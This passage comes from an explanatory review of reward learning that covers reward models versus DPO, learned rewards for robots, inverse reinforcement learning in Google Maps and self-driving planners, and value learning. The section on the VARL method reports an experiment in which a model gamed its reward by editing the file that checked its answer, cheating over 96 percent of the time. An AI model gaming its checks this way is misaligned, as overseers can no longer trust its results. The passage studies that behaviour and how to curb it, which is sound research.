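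Another change was to let a language model make the comparisons. In the approach Rafailov and colleagues describe, people write a text rubric, for example on harmlessness, and a model applies it to pairs of answers. This makes comparisons much cheaper, but the learned reward then reflects the model's biases.

Two reports from 2025 describe how laboratories combined these sources with outcomes that a computer can check. DeepSeek trained its R1 model first on a few thousand worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning on problems where a program could verify the answer. It scored those answers with fixed rules because it had found that policies could exploit neural reward models in large-scale training. For general requests it still used reward models trained on preferences, since fixed rules can't score a letter of condolence or a summary. Moonshot also used AI feedback to train Kimi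 K2. The model compares its own answers against written rubrics, and results from checkable tasks help keep its judgments accurate.

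## Are explicit rewards worth learning when direct methods exist?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, but the developers of the most capable models have mostly kept the reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is puzzling because a reward model is trained only on the comparisons, so it can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any. People don't supply new judgments when the reward model scores the language model's new answers, either. Yet training with a reward model often works better than training on the comparisons directly.

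The longer route trains the policy *online*, on answers the policy itself generates, while the original form of DPO trains it *offline*, on a fixed set of comparisons.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and people prefer A 80 percent of the time. Offline training adjusts the policy to match this preference, so it gives A with probability 0.8. Online training first fits a reward, which comes out 1.39 higher for A than for B. It then looks for the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy. As in maximum-entropy IRL, that policy gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(reward), so it also gives A with probability 0.8.

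Swamy and colleagues prove that this holds whenever two conditions are met. First, the reward models and the policies must be able to express the same set of rewards, where a policy's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. Second, both searches must find the exact optimum. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as it usually does, the policy network must also be able to represent the best of all possible policies. The result doesn't depend on how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover.

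The first condition seems nearly true in practice. Developers usually start the reward model from the same pretrained network as the policy and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

### Same data, different results

Swamy and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summaries from earlier RLHF research, using Pythia, a family of open language models. Both routes used the same comparisons, fine-tuned starting model and training algorithm, DPO. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them. The top- and bottom-ranked summaries then became a new training pair for DPO.

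The table shows how often GPT-4o judged a model's summary better than one written by a person. The percentages come from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

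Online training beat offline training by about six points with the same number of training steps. The last row is more surprising, because it shows that a reward model could still improve a policy that had already learned from the same comparisons. A second pass of offline DPO helped the smaller model less, raising it to 52.2.

Other research suggests that the choice between online and offline training matters more than the choice of algorithm. *Humanline* (2025) cites studies in which PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, performs about as well as offline DPO when trained on fixed data. Online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with ordinary online PPO.

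### Four explanations that fall short

The gap may arise partly because offline training can't keep the policy close to its starting model on answers that the comparisons don't cover. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but adding a penalty for this drift to DPO narrows the gap without closing it. In the Pythia tests, both routes also used the same form of penalty.

Another possible explanation is that the extra samples make the search easier, just as filling in more squares of a sudoku makes it easier to solve even if the original squares already determined the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added enough posts to nearly triple the online training set, and the win rate barely changed.

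Commercial reward models often learn from a wider range of data than policies do, which could also give them an advantage, but this can't explain a gap between models trained on the same data. Swamy and colleagues repeated the test using only summaries written by the fine-tuned model and labeled by GPT-4o. Online training on top of offline DPO still helped, but online training from the fine-tuned model now only matched offline DPO. They expected the match because the reward model was just relabeling the same model's summaries. It also suggests that part of the original gap arose because other models had written many of the summaries in the offline data.

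The remaining explanation is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model, which scores the complete answer, judged unfamiliar answers better than one built from a policy's word-by-word probabilities. But it also judged familiar kinds of answers better. This leaves unexplained why the ordinary reward model judges better, since both networks had the same starting point and the same data.

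### Judging an answer can be simpler than producing one

Checking that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall is easier than finding one, which requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Computer scientists call this difference the *generation-verification gap*. Swamy and colleagues propose that it explains their results and connect it to Ng and Russell's earlier argument that a reward describes a task more compactly than a policy does.

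On this account, the reward model learns a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning finds the best policy for that rule. The two steps therefore search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Offline DPO has to search all the policies the network can express, so it needs more data to find a good one. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, offline training would reach the same policy if its search were restricted in the same way. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction without learning the simple reward first.

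DPO's implicit reward has the same difficulty. Its score for each word has to account for everything that might follow, as the function Q does in IQ-Learn. We can get such scores from a policy by taking a logarithm, but getting them from a simple reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

Three experiments support the proposal:

- Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models of the same size. Much larger ones were no better.
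- When the task was to write a two-word summary, which is hardly more complex than judging one, online training gained about one point at most.
- Online training also gained nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a person's reference summary. Judging by this score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can simply write it out.

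The last two results could also have other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them, and the gap should also be smaller under the first rival explanation. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help, since it had no direct access to the reference summaries.

### Evidence against a simple version of the theory

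Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this account in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* If DPO's implicit reward is inaccurate because the network also has to learn to produce good answers, then the reward should be inaccurate when the network can't produce them. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a set of connected points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard.

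After training, the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 percent of the time on new examples, compared with 98.0 percent for an ordinary reward model. Yet the same network could not produce any correct routes. Razin and colleagues also prove that this is possible, because the implicit reward depends on how much training has changed an answer's probability. If training makes a correct answer 20 times as likely, from one in a billion to one in 50 million, the change is large enough to identify the answer, but the model will still almost never write it.

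"Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?" argues that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. Raising the reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. In tests with six language models, explicit reward models did better when the answers were paraphrased or translated, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to math or code.

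This weakens one piece of evidence for the generation-verification account, the inaccuracy of word-by-word rewards, but it doesn't account for the advantage of online training. It also gives another reason to train a separate reward model, since a score for the complete answer may better reflect the answer's meaning.

Judging can also be too hard for a small model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to evaluate its own answers, but its judgment barely improved, and the resulting reward model did not improve the policy. The same training raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter judge by 10 percent. By contrast, small reward models were sufficient for the summaries.

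The advantage of online training may also shrink as models grow. *Aletheia* (2026) compared online training with DPO for models that judge computer code. The gap fell from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 points at 14 billion. Some of the gap at the smaller size came from DPO models that produced unreadable verdicts, and the two training methods also used different algorithms.

The generation-verification account is plausible but remains a conjecture. It assumes that large networks need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they can express both. Swamy and colleagues did not measure how complex their reward models and policies were. They also predict that the advantage of online methods disappears with enough data, but it stayed roughly constant across the dataset sizes they tried.

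### How π*0.6 learns from its own attempts

Robotics has a similar gap between doing and judging. A person may need several tries to fold a shirt by remote control, but can see at a glance whether a robot has folded it properly. In theory, learning to judge can also take less data. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites a result in which the shortfall from imitating varied experts shrinks no faster than 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, while the error of a learned judge shrinks roughly as 1/n. With 100 times as much data, the first falls at most tenfold and the second about a hundredfold. But training the judge requires data labeled with rewards, which plain demonstrations don't have.

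Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence added such rewards to a vision-language-action model, producing π*0.6. Their method, RECAP, starts from a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then attempts a task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.

The reward follows a fixed formula: −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. A second network, the *value function*, predicts the total remaining reward from the camera images. For a successful attempt, this total is minus the number of steps left.

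The value function then shows which actions helped. Suppose it predicts that the robot needs 100 more steps. If it predicts 50 steps later that 30 remain, the robot is on course to finish in 80 and has gained 20. If the robot instead drops the shirt and needs another 120 after those 50 steps, it has lost 70. RECAP labels each action positive or negative by comparing this gain with a threshold for the task, except that it always labels human corrections positive.

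The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. At run time, engineers set the label to positive. This is supervised learning, much like the Decision Transformer, and it needs neither a simulator nor IRL's nested loop.

Adding the robot's own experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso making and on folding varied laundry. Success rates were above 90 percent on all the main tasks except varied laundry. On box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round of 600 independent attempts and 360 with corrections, then rose to about twice the original rate after the second.

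Two clothes-folding experiments give the clearest evidence that the reward itself helps, because during practice people gave no demonstrations or corrections and reported only whether each attempt had succeeded. In the first, which used T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts increased successes per hour by 50 percent. In the second, the robot often left the shirt's collar facing down at first, but after two rounds of 600 attempts it folded the shirt correctly 97 percent of the time.

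The way the policy used the reward also mattered. Amin and colleagues trained policies on the same robot data with two other algorithms, one of them a variant of PPO, and both policies completed far fewer shirts per hour. RECAP still needs people to label attempts, step in and reset the scene. The main tests compare it with other versions of the model, so they don't show whether the robot became faster than its human operators.

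### Can one reward model work for every robot?

A general reward model could replace the people who label attempts. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models for this job, including two they had trained. Each model rated the outcomes of 2,831 recorded attempts by 14 types of robot, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). People had checked the correct ratings used to score the models.

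The best model, RoboReward 8B, was off by an average of 0.67 points, and the worst by 1.61. GPT-5 averaged 0.81, but its error ranged from 0.28 on one collection of recordings to 1.37 on another. Even RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot, so a model with a low average error can still do poorly on a particular robot. The general models in the test date from 2025 and have since been superseded, so these scores are weak evidence of what the newest models can do.

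Lee and colleagues then used three sources of reward to train a robot arm on two new tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, from 20 trials each.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5 | 10 |
| A person | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained to estimate robots' progress, had an average error of 0.91 on the benchmark, only a quarter of a point more than RoboReward 8B. Yet practice with its ratings barely helped on the monkey task. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies (correlation 0.83). The exact differences on the real robot are uncertain because there were few trials and only two tasks.

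Small errors in a reward model can do a lot of harm. Suppose a policy succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, and the reward model labels all five correctly but also mislabels a tenth of the failures as successes. It then rewards about 15 attempts, nearly two thirds of which are failures.

Training these models also exposed a limitation of demonstrations. Most robot datasets contain only successes, so a reward model has no failures to compare them with. Lee and colleagues created failures by cutting videos short and by pairing them with the wrong instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. The smaller RoboReward model's error was 0.85 when trained with these examples and 1.45 without them, compared with 1.03 before any of this training. IRL instead compares demonstrations with the learner's own behavior, which is one reason the learner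 needs to practice.

### Rewards from demonstrations without IRL

In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got more out of successful demonstrations by training a model to predict how many seconds remain until a task is complete. The recordings' timestamps give the correct answers, so they could use more than 7,000 hours of data without anyone rating it. They turned the predictions into rewards with the potential-shaping formula, which gives the robot credit for getting closer to the goal. On real robots, this reward led to a success rate of 72.5 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for the strongest rival reward.

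Shaping makes the rewards that IRL recovers ambiguous. But it is useful here because shaping with even an inaccurate prediction leaves the best policy unchanged, though it can slow learning.

Time is an imperfect measure of progress, however. If an operator pauses for ten seconds, the remaining time falls by ten seconds, but the task doesn't advance. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore marked the stages and mistakes in 3,156 recordings by hand. They also point out that, unlike IRL, a progress model scores how far the task has advanced, even if the robot's method is completely different from the demonstrator's.

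In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from only five demonstrations per task. Their system tracks points on the gripper and the objects. A language model writes a short program that measures progress from those points, and an optimizer sets the program's numerical values. On a real robot arm, the same program worked without retraining when they changed the objects' positions, the camera angle or the objects themselves. This is good evidence that a compact reward can transfer, and an engineer can read the program. But much of the reward's structure came from the language model's general knowledge and from information about which objects mattered, which five demonstrations could hardly have supplied.

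### Having a reward and inferring one

The best-supported benefit of an explicit reward is that it lets a policy improve through practice. Online training improved a language model that had already learned from the same comparisons, and RECAP removed a mistake that imitation had left in place. The summaries give some support to the claim that rewards are more compact than policies, but this depends on the task and nobody has measured it directly. Rewards transfer in some cases, mostly when they leave out irrelevant details such as camera angle. The ability to inspect a reward largely disappeared when neural networks replaced lists of features, although programs like Xu and colleagues' bring some of it back.

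These are benefits of *having* a reward, and most of the rewards that produced them came from people's comparisons, ratings or success labels. Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues started from demonstrations, but they assumed that the recordings lead to success and learned to measure progress toward it. Unlike IRL, their methods did not have to infer what the demonstrator wanted from the demonstrator's choices.

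Neither Amin and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested a reward that IRL had inferred from the same demonstrations, so their results don't show that such a reward would have failed. But it would have had to be accurate, and for the shirts that means IRL would need to learn from recordings of good folds that the collar's direction matters more than, say, which sleeve the operator folds first. A person who labels a fold as a failure because the collar faces down supplies that information directly.

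## Where is inverse reinforcement learning still used, and why there?

A navigation app can record the route a driver takes, but nobody labels the drive a success or a failure. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) used such records for what was then the largest published application of IRL. Their road network has about 200 million states, each a road segment, and they learned from 110 million trips made over two weeks. The final reward function has 360 million parameters and took 1.4 GPU-years to train, or about 17 months on one graphics card.

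### Ten careful steps, then the best route

Maximum-entropy IRL is slow on a large map because it accounts for every path to the destination. Maximum margin planning, the method behind Crusher, is much faster because it needs only the best path, but it works poorly when drivers don't always take that path.

Barnes and colleagues combined the two in an algorithm called RHIP (receding horizon inverse planning). It first finds the best route from every segment to the destination under the current reward. Starting from the values of these routes, it runs the maximum-entropy calculation for a limited number of rounds, H, to get a probability for each turn. The simulated driver follows these probabilities for H steps and then takes the best route. The algorithm then adjusts the reward based on how the simulated trips differ from the recorded ones.

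With H at zero, RHIP is maximum margin planning, and with no limit on H it is maximum-entropy IRL. With H at 10, RHIP gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 percent faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way too, weighing the nearby options and only estimating the rest, but they did not test this separately.

The team also divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model. They simplified the road graph by merging segments that offer no choice of turn and splitting up the busiest junctions, which made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on the routes.

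### What the extra parameters learned

Accuracy here means the share of withheld trips for which the highest-reward route exactly matches the driver's. This measure is strict, since an average trip covers about 100 segments and one different turn counts as a miss. The worldwide driving model scored 0.496, compared with 0.389 for choosing the fastest route and 0.428 for a hand-tuned baseline that added penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Measured by overlap with the driver's route, the gain over the hand-tuned baseline was smaller, from 0.691 to 0.721.

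Barnes and colleagues compared simple and rich rewards in nine cities and their surroundings. The table shows the percentage of exact matches. Every row except the first uses the RHIP algorithm.

| Reward | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| Neural network | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| A separate number for every link in the network | 49.3 | 54.1 |
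| Neural network plus a number for every link | 50.3 | 55.6 |

For cars, replacing the weighted sum with a neural network added less than one point, while adding a number for every link added four more. Much of the improvement came from learning about individual roads rather than from a better general account of what drivers like. Some of those numbers correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large bonus that canceled the penalty for private roads. That bonus reflects the map error, not a preference for gates.

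Numbers like these can't transfer to another city because its links are different. When the researchers tested each region's reward model in the other regions, accuracy dropped, which they attribute to local preferences. A reward learned in Google Maps therefore works well for new destinations on familiar roads, but less well on unfamiliar roads.

The choice of IRL algorithm mattered less than the form of the reward. With the richest reward, RHIP matched 50.3 percent of car trips, maximum entropy 50.1 percent and Bayesian IRL 49.9 percent. The study calls RHIP's lead statistically significant, but only by accepting p-values as high as 0.122, where the usual limit is 0.05. A deep version of maximum margin planning was clearly worse, at 46.8 percent.

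### Why routing suits a reward

In route planning, the same reward works for every destination. In a town with 1,000 road segments and three exits from each, a table of rewards has 3,000 entries. A table that scores each exit for every destination has three million. A neural network could share much of that information between destinations, so the practical difference is smaller, but it would still have to learn what a route planner can calculate.

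Google can also compute the reward of each road segment once, in advance, store the results in a database, and run a fast, exact search when a request arrives. A cloned policy would have to run at every segment of a requested route, or about 100 times for an average trip. Barnes and colleagues consider that too slow for many online services.

This is a good engineering argument, but the RHIP experiments did not test it. They compared RHIP with the fastest route, the hand-tuned penalties and other IRL methods, but not with a cloned policy. The results show that learning a reward from drivers beats tuning one by hand, but not that it predicts routes better than copying the drivers would.

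### Choosing among a hundred trajectories

A moving car can brake and steer in endlessly many ways, far more than the few turns a road map offers at each junction. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner from the self-driving company Motional that narrows the choice by generating only 50 to 150 trajectories, from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A hand-written safety filter simulates the car following each trajectory for one second and then braking firmly while the vehicle ahead brakes hard. It rejects the trajectory if the gap would shrink below 1.5 meters. The learned reward, a small neural network, scores the rest using hand-built features such as the time to a collision and the sharpest change in acceleration.

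Training uses the maximum-entropy formula, but Z now has at most 150 terms, so a computer can add them up directly, without an inner loop. This makes training a classification problem, in which the network learns to pick the candidate closest to what the human driver did.

The team used about 556 hours of human driving data from Las Vegas and tested the planner on the Strip. Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator intervened twice because of bad driving. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the test rules required it. The drives were short, and the simulations compared the planner with two simple rules, one of which held a constant speed.

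Other planners of this kind followed. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) describes one that learned its reward from 80 hours of expert driving. In *TreeIRL* (2025), Tomov, Lee and colleagues, also at Motional, kept DriveIRL's scoring network but changed how the planner finds candidate trajectories. Their planner searches a tree of possible speed changes over the next eight seconds, then uses the learned reward to choose the most humanlike of the 100 most promising trajectories. The table shows results from public roads in Las Vegas.

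| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per instance of jerky driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 1.43 | 6.43 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 87.9 | 6.76 | 2.20 |
| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 7.68 | 2.83 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.89 | 13.42 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the learned reward. Adding it to the tree search more than doubled the distance between takeovers and made the ride much smoother. But the planners drove in different traffic, and TreeIRL and the tree search alone each had only about 15 takeovers. A fairer comparison comes from a simulation in which every planner faced the same 134 difficult cases of another car suddenly cutting in. TreeIRL collided in 19 percent of them and the tree search alone in 31 percent.

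TreeIRL and DriveIRL both use a learned reward, but TreeIRL drove more than 12 times as far between takeovers. Most of that safety gain came from its search, which follows a hand-written reward with heavy penalties for collisions. Waymo's BC-SAC similarly combined imitation of human driving with a hand-written safety reward. TreeIRL controls only the car's speed along its lane, so the tests did not measure how well it changes lanes.

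Tomov and colleagues also tested an imitation-trained model in simulation. It caused collisions in about 5 percent of 7,051 scenarios, compared with about 1 percent for TreeIRL and DriveIRL, and they left it out of the road tests. Its developers had built it to predict how vehicles move, not to drive one, so this is a weak test of cloning. TreeIRL uses the same model to predict what other road users will do.

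### Back in language models

One of the main obstacles to using IRL on robots is not knowing exactly how an action will change the state. Text generation doesn't have this obstacle, because the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the text with that token added.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to adapt IQ-Learn, which can recover a reward only if it knows which state is likely to come next. They rewrote the objective as

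minimize −log π(a|s) + λ[log π(a|s) + v(s) − γv(s′)]²

averaged over the tokens in the demonstrations. The first term is the log loss of ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so setting λ to zero gives SFT exactly. The expression in brackets has the same form as Cao and colleagues' formula for the reward that makes π the best policy and v its value. The extra term keeps that implied reward small, which links the probability of each token to the value of the text that follows it. Training needs only the demonstrations, and the model doesn't have to generate any text.

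On math problems, summaries and translation, this version of IRL scored slightly higher than SFT and produced more varied answers. It also held up better on the smallest summary datasets, where SFT began to overfit. With a 3-billion-parameter model, each update took 31 percent longer than with SFT. Generating fresh text for training would have more than doubled the time per update. In tests on a smaller model, generating fresh text improved variety but hardly changed accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that it helps so little because a model can't take back a wrong word, so it can't learn to recover from one. That explanation may not apply to newer models that reason at length and correct their earlier steps.

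They also checked whether the recovered rewards tracked answer quality. For versions trained partly on the model's own text, the rank correlation between an answer's reward and its measured quality was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and only 0.17 for math, where quality depends on the final number alone. Rewards calculated from an SFT model had correlations close to zero. Because they did not train a new policy on the recovered rewards, the study's gains show that IRL can be a better way to imitate but don't establish that its rewards are worth reusing.

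### A reward made of eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) trained policies on an inferred reward. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features, including its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. A simple classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the model's own answers using only these features, their squares and their products. If the classifier gives an answer a probability D of being a demonstration, the reward is log D, so raising D from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the reward from −0.69 to −0.11. PARED keeps retraining the classifier as the policy changes, as GAIL does.

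The researchers fitted separate rewards for adults and children and used both to train one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. Every method used the same 4,000 demonstrations, but the third ignored the example answers and maximized the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

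| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0 | |
| DPO | 46.9 | 82.0 |
| Average of the two scores | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 |

PARED improved on a model already trained on the same demonstrations, which suggests that SFT had not captured all the useful information in them. Its lead over DPO is less certain because the two confidence intervals overlap. (DPO used the demonstrations as the preferred answers and the model's own answers as the rejected ones.) The comparison with the plain average shows that the way the reward combined its features mattered after SFT but not without it.

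The 72.1 percent is weak evidence that PARED needs SFT first, because most of the shortfall came from one feature, length. When the researchers removed it, PARED reached 84.6 percent without SFT. On a different dataset, PARED did better starting from the original model (71.7 percent) than starting after SFT (66.6 percent).

Length also caused trouble in another test, in which the team trained the classifier once and then froze it. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate after SFT was only 58.1 percent. The cause was visible in the reward's coefficients, which favored longer answers. Early IRL was meant to allow this kind of inspection. But PARED's reward can be inspected only in part, since anyone can read the weight on helpfulness but not how a 27-billion-parameter model computed the helpfulness score.

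Results with a second model, Gemma 3-4B, were less favorable. PARED after SFT won 61.8 percent of decided comparisons with the original Gemma, while maximizing the average of the two scores won 75.9 percent, so the inferred reward was worse here than the scores that went into it. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek-V3.2, rather than humans, wrote the demonstrations in all of these tests. Another language model judged the results, so the experiments mostly measure how well a small model can imitate a larger one.

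### Demonstrations alongside a correctness check

Some tasks have answers that a program can check, but passing the check may not be enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined the check with a reward learned from demonstrations. In their method, VARL, a classifier estimates the probability D that an answer is a demonstration, and the reward is

reward = D if the answer passes the check, and 0 if it fails

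A bug fix with a D of 0.3 gets a reward of 0.3 if it passes its tests. A fix that fails them gets no reward, even if it looks perfectly human.

On bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent and kept its changes about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the tests alone reached about the same accuracy, but the model often rewrote the whole program despite instructions not to. Training on the learned reward alone produced small edits but no gain in accuracy. Damani and colleagues conclude that the style of an edit is easier to learn from demonstrations than its correctness.

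Another experiment let the model cheat at an arithmetic puzzle by changing the file that tested its answer. When the flawed check was the only reward, the cheating rate was above 96 percent, even with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. With VARL it was 1 percent, although a tenth of the demonstrations contained the same cheat. Cheating under VARL rose briefly early in training, then fell, probably because the classifier learned to recognize it as typical of the model. This protection depends on the demonstrators cheating much less often than the model.

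*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) removed the check. Its method, RARO, uses only expert answers to train a model to reason, with a critic that compares each expert answer with one from the model. On Countdown, a similar arithmetic puzzle, RARO nearly matched training with a correctness check. This seems to conflict with Damani and colleagues' results, where the classifier alone did not meaningfully improve accuracy on their version of the puzzle. The results probably differ because RARO's critic reasons before it decides and can work through the arithmetic, while VARL's classifier only outputs a score. If so, RARO should do best where a model can already check an answer for itself. *Escaping the Verifier* lists stability, the amount of data needed and larger models as open problems.

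### When does inferring a reward pay?

IRL requires a quick, easy way to find out what behavior a reward implies. Google has an exact route planner, Motional's cars choose from about 100 candidate trajectories, and a language model can be trained on text it generates. A robot that folds laundry has nothing comparable, which is consistent with how rarely IRL is used in that kind of robotics. Waymo had a fast simulator, and adversarial imitation outperformed behavioral cloning there.

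The successful cases also started from a description that already contained most of what mattered, such as a map or the time to a collision. Tucker and colleagues could run the Atari game Enduro as often as they liked, but still struggled to learn a reward from raw pixels. Damani and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a model to write stories. When the classifier was given the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and training became unstable. Training was steadier and the model scored higher when the classifier was given short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead.

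A reward also has to be useful for more decisions than the demonstrations cover, or a copied policy would do just as well. Routing meets this condition best, because the same link can be part of trips to millions of destinations. The driving planners meet it less fully, since each new traffic situation produces a new list of candidates. Wulfmeier and colleagues' method doesn't depend on it, because they used IRL only to improve the policy.

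Finally, the demonstrations have to contain something that people can't easily state or check. Drivers avoid certain junctions for reasons that no map records, and programmers recognize a tidy bug fix without being able to define one. A handwritten rule or a test tends to work better when one is available. Motional wrote its collision penalties by hand, and Damani and colleagues needed the tests to get correct bug fixes.

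PARED on Gemma shows that these conditions don't guarantee success. The model could practice freely, the features were informative and the reward applied to any prompt, yet a plain average of two scores did better. Those scores may already have captured most of what the judge's ratings depended on, in which case the last condition was not really met.

Even where IRL works, it rarely replaces cloning. Wulfmeier and colleagues began with a short phase of ordinary SFT, VARL started from an SFT model in two of its three tasks, and PARED's best result came after SFT. In these cases, developers can copy the demonstrations first and then use IRL to learn more from them, which takes some extra computation.

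## What does this record imply for teaching machines human values?

*Value learning* is the proposal to align AI by having it learn what people value, so that engineers don't have to write the objective by hand. In the early 2010s, many alignment researchers expected to use IRL for this. The simplest version of the plan was to gather an enormous record of human behavior, such as the internet, infer the reward function behind it, and train an AI to maximize that reward. Even people who worked on this plan considered it naive, but its premises are easy to see. It works only if people's behavior reveals their values, an algorithm can infer those values, and a machine that maximizes the result acts well.

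How demanding these premises are depends on what the machine has to learn. Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2017 experiments on learning from human comparisons, distinguishes two goals. *Narrow* value learning means learning what someone wants in a particular task, such as a dentist's appointment on Tuesday that doesn't clash with a meeting. *Ambitious* value learning means learning what the person wants in the very long run, well enough for a machine to keep pursuing it after the person has died. It has to cover questions that people are unsure about or answer inconsistently, such as how to weigh their own welfare against a stranger's.

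The applications of IRL that worked were all narrow. Google Maps has each driver's destination, most drivers choose sensible routes, and a wrong guess delays a driver by a few minutes. Christiano agrees that IRL can succeed in domains like this, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is approximately right. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. The routing results therefore support narrow value learning but provide very little evidence about whether ambitious value learning would work.

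Narrow learning might still achieve a lot. Christiano argues that people's everyday goals include staying in control of their AI systems and working out what they want, so a machine that served those goals well could help with the harder questions later.

### Unlimited data and one quiet evening

Christiano's main objection to the ambitious plan is that even an easier version of the problem is still wide open. In this version, which he calls the "easy goal inference problem," the algorithm has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

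A machine that acts on perfect predictions of a person's behavior only copies the person, mistakes included. To do better, it has to know which actions were mistakes, and predictive accuracy is a poor guide to that. For example, if someone saves for ten years to buy a house, a model that assumes they save because they enjoy it is wrong about their goal, yet it predicts their behavior correctly in every one of the 120 months except the month of the purchase.

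A smaller example shows what the algorithm is missing. A man spends a free evening watching television instead of calling his sister. Each row of this table gives an explanation for what he did.

| What he values | How he chooses | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Television 2, the call 1 | Takes the option he values more | Leave him alone |
| Television 1, the call 2 | Puts off anything that takes effort | Remind him to call |
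| Both 0 | Watches television out of habit, whatever he values | Nothing in particular |
| Television −2, the call −1 | Takes the option he values less | Turn the television off |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, meaning everything that turns the reward into behavior, including biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. If the algorithm knows nothing about the planner, then for any policy the machine follows, some reward function fits the person's behavior and makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

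When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. Any explanation has to reproduce the man's behavior, so a program that stores the behavior and adds "he values nothing" is about as short as an explanation can be. The last row of the table only adds two minus signs to the first, so it is hardly more complex. A sensible account of the man is probably longer than either, because it has to specify how strong each of his biases is and when it applies.

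Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments, not a proof, that sensible explanations are complex, and what counts as simple depends on the programming language. But the minus signs alone are a problem, because no reasonable measure of simplicity would strongly favor the first row over the last.

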